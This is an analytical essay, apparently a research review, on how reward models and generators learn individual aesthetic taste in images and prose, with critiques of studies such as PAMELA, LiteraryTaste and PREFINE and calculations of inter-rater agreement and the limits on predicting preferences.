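information in bits = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

When the model gives each of the two answers a probability of 0.5, the user's answer provides 1 bit of information. When it gives one of them a probability of 0.95, the user's answer provides 0.29 bits on average, so three or four of these predictable questions provide as much information as one uncertain question. Gwern guessed that well-chosen pairs could achieve more in 50 comparisons than the existing system did in 1,500.

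The calculation has a limit, because a model can be uncertain which of two pictures a person prefers for two reasons. The model may not have learned the person's taste yet, in which case their answer is useful. Or the person may have no preference between the pictures, in which case their answer is nearly random and provides almost no information about their taste. A good selection method has to choose pairs with the first kind of uncertainty and avoid those with the second.

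Long rating sessions can also distort what the model learns. Gwern had to try not to pick glossy but unoriginal pictures, particularly after many ratings. If tired users tend to pick whatever looks polished, their profiles will drift towards what most people prefer.

Another user replied to Gwern that, although most of the roughly 2,000 images they had ranked were unappealing, their profile had still captured some of their key tastes, including a liking for narrative detail. Midjourney has since changed the system, and its *Version 8.2* (2026) promises a much larger and better pool of images to rate and a better understanding of personal taste, especially for people with many ratings. A better pool should contain fewer malformed pictures, but the announcement doesn't mention choosing more informative pairs.

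### PAMELA: placing a new person among known raters

Research datasets make it possible to measure how well a model learns one person's taste, which Midjourney's users can only describe. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) presents PAMELA, a dataset of individual ratings of 5,077 pictures made by two recent generators, FLUX.2 and Google's Nano Banana. The pictures covered art and photographic subjects such as fashion, food and architecture. Fifteen people rated each picture on a slider from "bad" to "excellent", taking into account how beautiful it was and how much they liked it. About 200 people supplied roughly 70,000 ratings, or around 365 each before some exclusions.

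Most earlier datasets of AI-generated images have only one or two raters per image, so researchers can't tell whether an unusual rating is due to the picture or the rater. With 15 ratings of the same picture, they can see who disagrees with whom. The recent generators also make fewer obvious mistakes, so taste can affect the ratings more.

The PAMELA predictor uses embeddings of the picture, its prompt, and written descriptions of the picture and the rater. The rater's description includes details such as age and gender. The predictor also has a user embedding for each person in the training data, which is a list of numbers that training adjusts to help predict that person's ratings. A small network combines all of this into a predicted rating. Maerten and colleagues also trained the predictor on two older sets of personal ratings, one of artworks and one of photographs.

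A new user has no embedding yet, so the method borrows one. The person rates 15 pictures, and the program averages the embeddings of those pictures, giving more weight to the ones they rated higher. It does the same for everyone in the training data, finds the five people whose averages are most similar, and blends their user embeddings:

new user's embedding = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₅e₅, with each w proportional to e^(similarity / 0.1)

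In this formula, e₁ to e₅ are the neighbors' embeddings, and the weights w add up to 1. If there were just two neighbors, with similarities of 0.90 and 0.80, the closer one would get 73% of the weight and the other 27%.

This average describes someone's taste only roughly. It weights each picture by its rating, so a picture the person disliked still pulls the average towards itself, though less strongly than one they loved. Two people with identical tastes can also get different averages because they rated different pictures.

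The table shows pairwise accuracy on the ratings of 27 people who were not in the training data. The middle column uses each person's ratings. The last column uses ratings averaged over people, which PAMELA predicted without any information about the user.

| Scorer | Individual's ratings (%) | Average ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| ImageReward | 59.8 | 57.6 |
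| HPSv3 | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| PAMELA | 66.3 | 68.0 |

PAMELA beat HPSv3 by two percentage points at predicting individual people's preferences. Even this small lead is uncertain, because PAMELA's 66.3% accuracy is the best result from 11 settings, which Maerten and colleagues appear to have compared on the test set. The settings varied the number of pictures that the new person rated and the number of neighbors. The lowest accuracy was 63.7%, and three settings scored below HPSv3. Raising the number of rated pictures from 15 to 20 or 25 lowered accuracy to about 65%, although a method that was learning someone's taste should usually improve with more ratings.

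Borrowed embeddings may not help at all. Maerten and colleagues also trained a version without user embeddings and averaged the results over all three datasets. For people in the training data, accuracy fell from 73.1% to about 71%, so an embedding learned from someone's own ratings added about two percentage points. For new people, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 71.9% without embeddings. PAMELA's lead over HPSv3 among new users therefore probably comes from something else, such as training on ratings of the same kind of pictures.

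### When two people disagree

A model can have high pairwise accuracy without learning much about an individual's taste, because everyone agrees about some pictures. Maerten and colleagues therefore looked separately at pairs on which people made opposite choices. A score that ignores the viewer ranks such a pair the same way for both people, so it is right for only one of them, which gives an accuracy of 50%. PAMELA was right 61.4% of the time for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people.

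These numbers are the most direct measure of how well the model predicts personal taste. They show that it learned something about people with hundreds of ratings, but very little about newcomers with 15. They may slightly overstate how well it learned individual taste. If ten people preferred one picture and five the other, and all 15 choices counted, a population score could be right two-thirds of the time without using any information about the individuals. Maerten and colleagues don't give HPSv3's accuracy on the same pairs, which would settle whether the numbers are overstated.

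Noise in the ratings also limits accuracy. People rating on a continuous slider seldom give two pictures the same rating, even if they like both equally. When the researchers dropped pairs with only slightly different ratings, PAMELA's overall accuracy rose to nearly 80%. HPSv3's rose too, and the gap between them widened slightly. So low accuracy across all pairs doesn't mean the model often misjudges strong preferences.

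### Did people prefer the pictures made for them?

Maerten and colleagues tested whether the predictor could guide image generation by using it to search for better prompts, leaving the generator unchanged. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, FLUX.2-dev made a picture from each, and the predictor scored the pictures for one particular user. The language model then received the highest-scoring prompt and wrote new variations, for up to five rounds. Six people from the training data made 7,650 comparisons over 18 prompts, without knowing how any picture had been made.

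| What the prompt search aimed at | Elo score | Predicted wins against the untuned picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA score for the viewer | 1065 | 57 |
| PAMELA score for another user | 1038 | 53 |
| Nothing (untuned) | 1016 | 50 |
| HPSv3 score | 959 | 42 |
| Score from Q-Align, another general scorer | 922 | 37 |

Pictures tuned to the viewer led the untuned ones by 49 points. Pictures tuned to someone else also led by 22 points, so that much of the gain reflects qualities that these users generally liked. Personalization accounts for the other 27 points. With a lead of that size, people would choose a picture tuned to themselves over one tuned to another user about 54% of the time, and might not notice that anything had been personalized.

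Even 27 points may overstate what a user would gain in practice, because a picture tuned to someone else can contain things the viewer dislikes. Pictures tuned to the group's average taste would have been a better comparison. PAMELA can produce the average score needed to make them, but the study didn't include them. The result also comes from only six people, all of whom had given the model many ratings, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for new users.

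Some of the gain from personalization may have come from changing what the images showed. The language model had instructions to keep the content of each prompt, but it didn't always follow them. When one prompt asked for houseplants against raw concrete walls, two separate searches for one user both added a "mystical forest", and two for another user both moved the scene to a city street. This consistency suggests that the predictor favored particular content for each user. It also fits what the niji developers noticed, that a model has trouble learning which styles someone likes without also learning which subjects they like.

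The poor results for HPSv3 and Q-Align fit the over-optimization seen in tuned generators. Maerten and colleagues describe the resulting pictures as increasingly generic and oversaturated. This helps explain PAMELA's more modest success. A scorer trained on recent pictures can improve on the original even when it is personalized for the wrong person, whereas a scorer that predicts average ratings almost as well can make pictures worse.

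### Fitting a person's weights at test time

A simpler way to represent taste is to assume that everyone judges the same features but weighs them differently. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, built a personalized reward model on this assumption. They had a vision-language model label 50,000 pictures with about 512 visual attributes, such as art style, palette and mood, and compressed the labels into 50 dimensions. They then trained a network to score any picture on each dimension. A user's reward is a weighted sum:

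reward for user u = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ₅₀s₅₀

The scores s are the same for everyone. Only the weights λ differ between users, and the program fits them to each user's recorded choices. Suppose one dimension roughly measured muted color and another measured clutter, and a user had weights of 1 and −0.5 on them. If picture A scores 0.8 higher than B on muted color and 0.4 higher on clutter, its reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 higher. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives A a 65% chance of being chosen over B.

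Fifty weights are still a lot to learn from a dozen choices. Bai and colleagues therefore split each weight into a part that all users share and a personal deviation, and penalize large deviations. This keeps a user's weights close to the average when few choices are recorded, and lets them move further away as more are added.

A test of the method covered 631 users of Kirstain and colleagues' application, with 50 choices held back from each. Personal weights correctly predicted 77.1% of the held-back choices, compared with 69.5% for one set of weights shared by everyone. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 percentage points in every group, from users with 11 to 20 training pairs to those with more than 60.

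This is a much larger gain than PAMELA's, and the comparison is fairer because both versions learned from the same choices. But some of the gain may not come from taste. The users wrote their own prompts, so personal weights can also reflect the subjects they kept returning to and what they meant by their requests. Consecutive choices also often share a picture, because the application replaced only the losing one. Unless all the choices for a prompt were kept together in either the training set or the test set, some test pictures could also have appeared in the training choices, which would favor the personal weights.

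Bai and colleagues used the weights to personalize pictures without retraining the generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5. They passed the gradient of the personal reward back through the denoising steps to the starting noise and adjusted the noise 30 times. The personalized pictures won 63.0% of comparisons with ordinary ones. The rate was 58.5% for an older method that fine-tunes the generator and 55.7% for adding a written description of the user's taste to the prompt.

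However, the users never saw these pictures. GPT-5.5 judged them after reading ten of each user's past choices and writing its own profile of the person. General scorers such as PickScore didn't consistently rate the personalized pictures higher, so GPT-5.5 was probably not just rewarding extra polish. The result shows that the pictures moved towards the taste GPT-5.5 inferred for each user, which may not match what the user would like.

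### LiteraryTaste: 60 readers and 2,000 pairs of passages

Some of the best data on personal taste in writing also comes from Midjourney. For *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), Midjourney researchers and several university colleagues paid 60 people $100 each to answer a survey about their reading and pick the passage they preferred in each of 100 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long and came from out-of-copyright fiction, modern novels, Reddit stories, poems and stories by expert writers. Of the 2,000 pairs, 600 included a passage by a language model, and the rest contained only human writing. Three people judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance.

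For each reader, Chung and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of ModernBERT, a fairly small language model that reads text but doesn't write it. They trained it with the Bradley-Terry penalty on 90 of the reader's choices, tested it on the other ten, and repeated this ten times so that every choice was tested once. The personal models averaged 75.8% accuracy. A collective model, trained and tested on the majority choice for each pair, reached 67.7%.

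The two figures are not comparable, and the personal one is almost certainly too high. Taken at face value, they would suggest that a model can learn one reader's taste more easily than the shared taste of a group, and from fewer than a hundred choices. That would be a better result than PAMELA's for pictures.

The problem is that the researchers kept the best of ten test results. Each training run made ten passes, called epochs, through the data, and they measured test accuracy after each one. With about ten pairs in a test set, luck has a large effect on which epoch looks best. A model that guesses at random gets at least seven out of ten right 17% of the time. The best of ten independent models guessing at random gets 7.4 right on average, which would appear as 74% accuracy even though the models had learned nothing about the reader.

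The real inflation is smaller because successive epochs of the same model make many of the same predictions, so picking the best of ten raises the score less than it would if they were independent. We can't tell from the published average how much smaller it is. The collective model's test sets had about 200 pairs, and on sets that size the best of ten independent coin-flippers would average only about 55%. The selection therefore favors the personal models, and it could account for the whole eight-point difference.

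The same doubt applies to the finding that 15 choices are enough for about 70% accuracy. Chung and colleagues base their recommendation to collect 15 choices on this finding, but a model that guesses at random could reach the same accuracy under this procedure.

Methods that didn't involve picking an epoch give a more realistic estimate. Logistic regression, which learns one weight for each number in the passages' embeddings, predicted about 62% of a reader's choices. A language model that wrote a description of the reader's taste from 90 choices and then used it to predict the rest scored 61%. Language models given only five of the reader's choices scored about 55%. The fine-tuned models might outscore all of these with a better selection procedure, but we can't tell from the published results.

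It is also unclear how much of that 62% reflects personal taste. Another model in the study starts with weights shared by all readers and adjusts them using each reader's survey answers. It predicted 63.4% of the choices of readers who were not in its training data, slightly more than logistic regression did after training on 90 of the reader's own choices. Its test sets held several hundred pairs, so picking a good epoch could have added little to its score. Shared taste may account for much of what both models learned. However, a plain logistic regression trained on everyone's choices and survey answers predicted only 52% of new readers' choices, so the results depend heavily on the training method.

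The text results lack the comparison that Bai and colleagues made for images, in which a personal model and a shared model both predict the same individual's choices. The collective model's 67.7% isn't a substitute because that model predicts a majority vote, which averages out some of the differences between readers. OpenAI's o4-mini did about as well as the collective model without any examples, so a general language model can already predict a good deal of what most readers prefer.

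Gwern's complaint about random pairs applies here too. In 400 of the pairs, a person and a language model wrote about the same topic. In the others, a reader might have to choose between a Renaissance love poem and a page of a modern thriller, and the choice could depend on the period, the subject, the form or the quality of the prose. A writing assistant needs to predict which of two drafts of the same scene the reader would prefer, and a hundred such choices may be little help with that.

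The data does give some idea of how readers differ. Chung and colleagues used a language model to identify 13 qualities in the passages, then estimated how much each reader favored them. Most readers had fairly mild preferences that varied from person to person, and a few had strong ones, including one who especially liked dialogue. On average, readers favored suspense and vivid sensory detail and disliked repetition and fragmented sentences. Only six of the 60 readers preferred the human passages overall to those by language models, but the human passages were cut at random from longer works, so many must have started mid-scene.

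### Writing stories for a particular reader

Chung and colleagues didn't use their models to write anything, but *PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) tries to write stories for individuals without training a model on their choices. A language model reads a short record of the person's preferences and describes their taste. Playing the part of that person, it then lists three to five criteria for a good story, criticizes a draft against them and suggests changes. Another copy of the model rewrites the draft, and the cycle repeats up to seven times.

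In one test, a model trained to imitate individual readers' judgments compared the stories. PREFINE's stories beat unrevised ones 98% of the time, but stories revised with the same fixed criteria for everyone did so 96% of the time, so this result is almost no evidence of personalization. PREFINE's 83% win rate against the fixed-criteria stories is better evidence. It also won 67% of the time against a model that had the person's record in its prompt. However, the record in this test was a single choice between two plots, which is hardly enough to reveal a stable taste.

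A second test used four of each person's film reviews. GPT-4o rated PREFINE's stories 7.49 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.34 for revision with fixed criteria and 7.25 for no revision. A simpler version that used the reviews directly, with no written description or personal criteria, scored 7.53. The personal criteria therefore made no visible difference here, though they seemed important in the first test.

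Ueda and Takayanagi also had fourteen graduate students describe their tastes and rate stories written for them. Each student rated four sets of three stories, with the stories in each set written by different methods. Their ratings also favored PREFINE. This is better evidence than a model's judgment because the students were judging their own satisfaction, but 56 sets are too few to measure the size of the benefit very precisely.

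In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) started instead from the answers that people rejected. Ordinary preference training treats the rejected answer as worse, although some people might have good reasons to want it. For example, someone asking how to transport brownies to a cake sale may prefer a short answer or one that covers packaging. Balepur and colleagues had a large language model describe the sort of person who would prefer each answer, then trained a smaller model to produce the answer that suits a given description.

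Most of the results rest on GPT-4o's judgments, which showed the largest improvements for the less common needs behind rejected answers. Eight people also wrote 144 descriptions of their own and rated the answers, and they too found that the new model suited their descriptions better than one with standard DPO training. The texts were answers to questions, replies in conversations and memory aids for vocabulary, not stories or poems. The people also stated what they wanted in words, so the model had to follow a description rather than discover a taste. Following descriptions may be of limited help with fiction, since readers' survey answers in LiteraryTaste were a poor guide to what they chose.

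### From predicting a taste to satisfying it

A model can predict someone's choices and still guide an image generator poorly. For example, HPSv3 predicted individuals' ratings almost as accurately as PAMELA did, but people liked the images made with it less than the untuned images.

A model can also satisfy a person's taste without predicting any choices. A Midjourney moodboard gives the model examples of what the user likes, and Chakrabarty and colleagues did something similar for prose by fine-tuning on a single author's books. But the authors in that study weren't necessarily the readers' favorites, so we don't yet know whether people would be happier with prose modelled on books they love.

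The evidence doesn't yet show that models learn personal taste better in pictures than in prose. The prediction studies differ in almost everything that could affect accuracy, including how many choices each person made and how similar the two options were. PAMELA's user study is more rigorous than any of the tests with readers, but it found only a small benefit. The students' ratings of PREFINE suggest a benefit for text too, but nobody has measured it on the same scale.

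Researchers could compare the two media directly by asking the same people to choose between pictures made from the same prompt and between short passages that tell the same events. After an equal number of choices in each medium, each participant would compare four new versions: one tuned to their own taste, one to another participant's, one to the group's average, and one untuned. If participants preferred the version tuned to their own taste over the average one by a wider margin for pictures than for passages, personalization would help explain why people find it easier to get pictures they like than writing they like.

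## Do people agree more about images than about writing?

The evidence that people agree more about images than about writing is mixed, and the choice of pairs and raters seems to affect agreement at least as much as the medium does. ImageReward's annotators agreed on 65% of pairs, while the readers in LiteraryTaste agreed only a little more often than chance, but other studies found high agreement about stories. Agreement matters because an ordinary reward model gives an output the same score for every user, so it works best when people like the same things. If people did agree more about images, image generators would have an easier target than language models.

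### Putting the figures on one scale

Some studies report raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two people make the same choice. Others report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the raw agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. If both outputs are equally likely to be chosen, two people choosing at random agree half the time. Then e is 0.5 and the formula simplifies:

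kappa = 2a − 1, or a = (1 + kappa) / 2

A raw agreement of 65.3% therefore equals a kappa of 0.31, and a kappa of 0.14 equals a raw agreement of 57%.

| What people compared | Raw agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Images in ImageReward's data | 65 | 0.31 |
| Images in HPDv2, the data behind HPSv2 | 78 | 0.56 |
| Short passages in LiteraryTaste | 57 | 0.14 |
| Stories from Qwen3-4B before and after tuning | 81 | 0.61 |

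The LiteraryTaste figure is an average over 20 groups of three readers. Chung and colleagues found kappas from −0.02 to 0.38, so some groups agreed no more than they would by chance and others agreed more than ImageReward's annotators. Readers could also answer "unsure", which the conversion ignores, so the 57% is approximate.

The table gives a kappa of 0.61 for the stories, but Motwani and colleagues report 0.55. Their three annotators all agreed on 70.8% of story pairs. On the rest, only two of the three agreed, so any two annotators agreed on average about 81% of the time (70.8 + 29.2/3). This is within the reported range of 77% to 85%. The lower kappa probably comes from a different estimate of chance agreement. The table uses 50% for every row to keep the figures comparable. However, the annotators preferred the tuned model's story 70.5% of the time, and two people who did so at random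 would agree on 58% of story pairs (0.705² + 0.295²), which gives a kappa of about 0.53.

The table leaves out two other figures for images because it's unclear exactly what they measure. Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 59.9% for HPDv2 and 76.5% for their own dataset, HPDv3. They define convergence only as agreement among annotators who judge images with the same prompt, and give no formula. It probably isn't raw agreement, because Wu and colleagues report 78.1% for HPDv2. One guess is that convergence is corrected for chance, since 78.1% converts to a kappa of 0.56, close to 59.9%. In that case, 76.5% would mean a raw agreement of about 88%.

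### Why agreement depends on the pairs and the raters

People agree more when one output is clearly better. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if one picture's score is one point higher than another's, 73% of people choose it, and two people agree 61% of the time. With a two-point gap, 88% choose it and two people agree 79% of the time. Agreement rises by 18 percentage points even though people's tastes are no more alike.

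The HPDv2 test set shows how large this effect can be. Ten people ranked each set of images. They agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 61.6% of the time when comparing two older systems, FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP. They agreed 65.2% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0, almost the same as the figure for ImageReward, whose images all come from versions of Stable Diffusion. The gap between the two image datasets in the table may therefore have little to do with the annotators.

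Large differences in quality may also explain the high agreement about Qwen3-4B's stories, since tuning often made them better. Most pairs in LiteraryTaste, by contrast, are unrelated passages, and two readers with the same idea of good prose can still disagree about those. The image annotators compared pictures made for the same prompt, and could often choose the one that followed it. It would be fairer to compare their agreement with agreement on the LiteraryTaste pairs that share a topic, but the published average combines those with the unrelated pairs.

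Training and selecting raters can raise agreement too. Xu and colleagues trained their annotators with written criteria, and inspectors sent invalid work back for relabeling. The researchers agreed with each other on 71.2% of pairs and the annotators on 65.3%, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference may be chance. Ma and colleagues accepted only annotators who matched professional artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Such a test excludes careless people, but also people whose taste differs from the artists'. Chung and colleagues looked for readers with varied backgrounds and tested only whether they were paying attention.

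Researchers can raise agreement by dropping pairs that divide people. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset split people 90 to 10 and the other half split them evenly. Two people would agree on 82% of the first half and 50% of the second, or 66% overall. Dropping the evenly split pairs would raise agreement to 82%. HPSv3's training data and WritingPreferenceBench both went through this kind of filter, so the filter would partly explain high agreement in either.

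Given these differences, the table gives little support to the idea that people agree more about images. Where the outputs often differed clearly in quality, agreement was 78% for images and 81% for stories. Where they didn't, or had little in common, agreement was 65% for images and 57% for passages. The medium could explain that eight-point difference, but so could the unrelated passages and the untrained readers.

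### What agreement implies for a shared score

Agreement limits how well any model can predict people's choices without information about who is choosing. Suppose that a share p of people prefer the more popular output in a pair, and call m = 2p − 1 the margin. It runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous choice. Two facts follow for each pair:

chance that two people agree = p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + m²) / 2

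accuracy of always predicting the popular choice = p = (1 + m) / 2

If people agree with probability a across all pairs, the average of m² must be 2a − 1. The best possible accuracy depends on the average of m, which agreement doesn't fix exactly but does limit. Since m lies between 0 and 1, m² is never larger than m, so the average of m is at least 2a − 1. An average of squares is also never smaller than the square of the average, so the average of m is at most √(2a − 1). Putting both limits into the accuracy formula gives:

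a ≤ accuracy of the best shared predictor ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With 65.3% agreement, the best predictor that gives everyone the same answer is right between 65% and 78% of the time. Its accuracy is 65% if people are unanimous on 31% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, where it can only guess, and 78% if every pair splits people 78 to 22. The same calculation gives 57% to 69% for the passages in LiteraryTaste, 78% to 87% for HPDv2 and 81% to 89% for the Qwen3-4B stories.

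These limits rest on several assumptions:

- The raters whose agreement is measured and the people whose choices are predicted come from the same population and judge the same kinds of pairs.
- Everyone chooses independently and has to pick one of the two outputs.
- The test counts individual choices. A shared predictor could in principle match every majority vote, however much individuals disagree.
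- The predictor can treat each pair separately. A reward model has to put all the outputs in one order, which it can't do correctly if most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Its best accuracy could then fall below the lower limit.

HPDv2 provides a partial check of this prediction. Wu and colleagues report that an individual matched the annotators' averaged ranking 85.0% of the time, within the predicted range of 78% to 87%. HPSv3 and DiT-Reward have since scored 85.4% and 85.6% on that test. If the test counts individual choices, a better model could learn little more about shared taste from these images.

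ImageReward's data is harder to interpret. The best reward models score 67% on its test, which could be close to the highest a shared score can reach or up to 11 points below it. Xu and colleagues also chose the test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers, so this range may not apply exactly to the test. They also report that an annotator agreed with the choice of most annotators only 53.9% of the time, less often than with a single other annotator. This doesn't fit the calculation, because a majority should be easier to match than one person. It may be an error or the result of ties in a small group.

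Researchers can measure a population's average preference precisely even when individuals agree little. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, two people's beauty ratings of the same images had an average correlation of only 0.40. But when the researchers split the raters into two random halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976, because individual differences mostly cancel out in a large group. With a correlation of 0.40 between individuals, the averages of two groups of 60 people should correlate at about 0.98. A reward model can therefore learn accurately what people like on average and still often be wrong about what an individual user likes.

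### Faces, landscapes, buildings and paintings

Agreement about images also depends heavily on what they show. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared faces, natural landscapes, architecture and artworks. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), people rated how pleasing they found each image and, in a separate task, pressed keys rapidly to keep their favorites on the screen. On both measures, people agreed most about faces, then about landscapes, and very little about buildings or art.

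*The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) reports agreement of 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for visual art. These figures are probably correlations, like those Chamberlain gives for an earlier study by Vessel and Rubin. They can't be the percentage of image pairs on which two people made the same choice, because 8% is far less agreement than random choices would produce. In Vessel and Rubin's study, the correlation between two people's preferences averaged 0.46 for real-world scenes and 0.20 for abstract images.

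A correlation can be turned into a rate of agreement if people's ratings roughly follow bell curves. For two people whose ratings have a correlation of ρ, the chance that they put two random images in the same order is:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

This gives 65% for the real-world scenes and 56% for the abstract images. If the 2018 figures are also correlations, they convert to 73% for faces, 59% for landscapes, 54% for architecture and 53% for art. The 57% for random passages in LiteraryTaste is therefore close to the figure for abstract images, and agreement varies more among types of picture than between pictures and prose.

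Vessel suggests that different people learn to value similar features in faces and landscapes because judgments of these are more likely to affect daily decisions. High agreement about faces might also help explain why reward models learned to favor attractive ones, since a single score for all users can most easily capture the preferences that most people share. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* also reports much lower agreement about abstract images than about faces and landscapes. It found that only environment, including the environment that family members share, seems to affect how typical a person's taste in abstract images is. Agreement about such images could therefore depend on who judges them.

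### Personal taste or inconsistency?

Two people can disagree because their tastes differ or because at least one of them would choose differently on another day. A personalized model can learn only the differences in taste. Researchers distinguish these causes by asking people to judge the same images again.

Tractinsky and Klimov review this research in *Beautiful secrets* (2022) because they want people to log in to computers by recognizing pictures they like, which works only if people's preferences are stable. In Vessel and Rubin's study, a person's preferences in the two halves of the session had an average correlation of 0.71 for real-world scenes and 0.67 for abstract images. People were almost equally consistent about both, even though they agreed with each other much less about the abstract ones. Vessel and colleagues found similar consistency for faces, landscapes, architecture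 and art, so inconsistency within each person can't explain why people agree so little about art.

These correlations give a rough estimate of how much ratings depend on shared taste, personal taste and inconsistency. Suppose each rating is the sum of a shared part, a stable personal part and random variation. The correlation between two people's ratings then equals the fraction of variation that comes from shared taste, and the correlation between one person's two sets of ratings equals the fraction that comes from shared and personal taste together. For abstract images, shared taste accounts for 20% of the variation, personal taste for 47% (0.67 − 0.20) and inconsistency for 33%. Hönekopp introduced a similar method, according to *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*.

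The same model gives the highest accuracy that a shared or a personal score could reach. A score that perfectly captured the shared part of people's ratings would correlate with one person's ratings at the square root of the correlation between two people's ratings. A perfect personal score would correlate with the person's ratings at the square root of the correlation between their own repeated ratings. The formula above converts these correlations into pairwise accuracy.

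| Images | Shared taste (%) | Personal taste (%) | Inconsistency (%) | Best shared score: accuracy (%) | Best personal score: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world scenes | 46 | 25 | 29 | 74 | 82 |
| Abstract images | 20 | 47 | 33 | 65 | 81 |

By this estimate, personalization could add 8 points of accuracy for scenes and 16 for abstract images. The estimate for personal taste may be too high, because people made both sets of judgments in one session, so the effects of a passing mood or a memory of earlier answers would be counted as stable taste.

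People also differ in how consistent they are. In another study that Tractinsky and Klimov describe, participants rated 50 images twice, seeing each one for half a second the first time and ten seconds the second. The median correlation between a person's two sets of ratings was 0.60, but individual values ranged from −0.09 to 0.90. The viewing times probably made participants less consistent than with normal viewing. Even so, the choices of someone near the bottom of that range would give a model almost no consistent preference to learn.

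There is no comparable evidence for the readers in LiteraryTaste. Their low agreement could come from strong personal tastes, or from having to choose between two unrelated passages, a choice they might make differently the next day.

### How do individual tastes differ?

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalyzed ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. Shared preference was weakest for jokes, the only written material. The population's average rating correlated at 0.34 with an individual's ratings for jokes, compared with about 0.44 for artworks and 0.59 for facial attractiveness. This fits the idea that people agree less about writing, but jokes are a very particular kind of text, and some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency in individuals' own ratings.

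Higashi mainly asked how people's preferences differ. Everyone might like the same features but care about them to different degrees, or some people might like what others dislike. People might also react to particular items in ways that no general feature predicts. Higashi built a model for each possibility and tested how well it predicted the ratings of people it had not been trained on, given a small sample of their judgments.

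For faces, it was enough to assume that people care about the same features to different degrees. Also allowing opposite preferences hardly improved the predictions for faces, but it did improve them for artworks. With 100 ratings from each person, the correlation between predicted and actual artwork ratings rose from 0.43 for a population model to 0.55 when people could differ in how much they cared about each feature, and to 0.58 when they could also have opposite preferences.

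People differed most in how much they liked abstract art compared with figurative art, which depicts recognizable things. The population leaned towards figurative art, but 28% of raters leaned towards abstract art. Preferences formed a single hump centered only 0.62 standard deviations from neutral, and a bell curve centered there would put about 27% of people on the abstract side. A shared score favors figurative art even though these people prefer abstract art. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor would be a particularly bad guide to their tastes because it gives abstract paintings low scores.

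The 28% can't be treated as a fixed fact about art, because 129 university students in Japan and China differed much less from one another when they rated 2,345 of the same artworks. Across all features together, 3.1% of the students had preferences that ran against the population's, compared with 9.6% of the original raters. Accounting for personal differences in how much people cared about each feature raised the correlation by only 0.03, compared with 0.12 in the original group. Reducing the original group to the same size didn't remove the difference. Higashi couldn't determine whether it came from culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale. The study was also exploratory, and Higashi arrived at the explanation for artworks after seeing the results, although the second group provided some test of it.

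The students also rated fashion and landscape photographs, so Higashi could check whether unusual taste carries over from one subject to another. People whose taste was close to the population's in one area tended to be close to it in the others. But preferences opposite to the population's in art didn't predict opposite preferences in fashion or landscapes. A personal profile learned from paintings may therefore be little help in predicting whether someone's taste in clothes is also opposite to the population's.

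### Does low agreement hinder personalization?

Disagreement between people always limits how accurately a shared score can predict their ratings. A score fitted to each person can do better if the disagreement comes from stable taste rather than inconsistent ratings. Higashi's results fit this. With 20 ratings from each person, accounting for personal differences in emphasis improved predictions about three times as much for artworks as for faces, and not at all for one set of faces on which raters closely agreed. It also improved predictions for jokes, so at least some of the disagreement about jokes reflects stable taste.

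For artworks, twenty ratings also brought three-quarters of the improvement that 100 ratings did. People disagreed along a few common lines, such as abstract against figurative, and the model had already learned these from other raters, so it only had to find a new person's place on each one. Twenty ratings would be far less useful if each person's taste differed in its own way. The ratings also revealed more than a questionnaire might have. Higashi could predict a person's liking for abstract art from what the model had learned about them, but not their age, sex or stated interest in art.

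For prose, how much personal scores could improve on a shared score depends on how consistent each reader is. At 57% agreement between readers, a shared score can predict at most 69% of individual choices between passages like those in LiteraryTaste. If readers are as consistent as people who judge abstract images, a personal score could reach about 81%. If readers would repeat their own choices only 57% of the time, personal scores would have the same 69% limit, and more data about each reader wouldn't raise it. Researchers could measure this consistency by asking readers to judge some of the same pairs again a few weeks later.

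## Does it matter that images are quicker to judge?

Choosing between two short passages takes a minute or more, compared with a few seconds for two pictures. Readers therefore make fewer choices in an hour, and a model will probably learn their preferences more slowly, even if they are as consistent as people who judge pictures. Developers can compensate for this difference in several ways. The difference probably matters more to a user who wants to generate several versions and keep the best one.

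### Judging beauty at a glance

People form an impression of a picture's beauty almost immediately. In *Dynamic neural representations of scene beauty are relatively unaffected by stimulus timing*, Nara, Becker and colleagues (2026) showed 29 people 100 photographs for a tenth of a second each and asked them to rate each one's beauty. The average ratings correlated at 0.93 with those of other people who, in an earlier experiment, saw the same photographs for 1.45 seconds. The match may be unusually close because the photographs came in equal numbers from the attractive and unattractive ends of a rating database. Participants also saw each photograph seven times.

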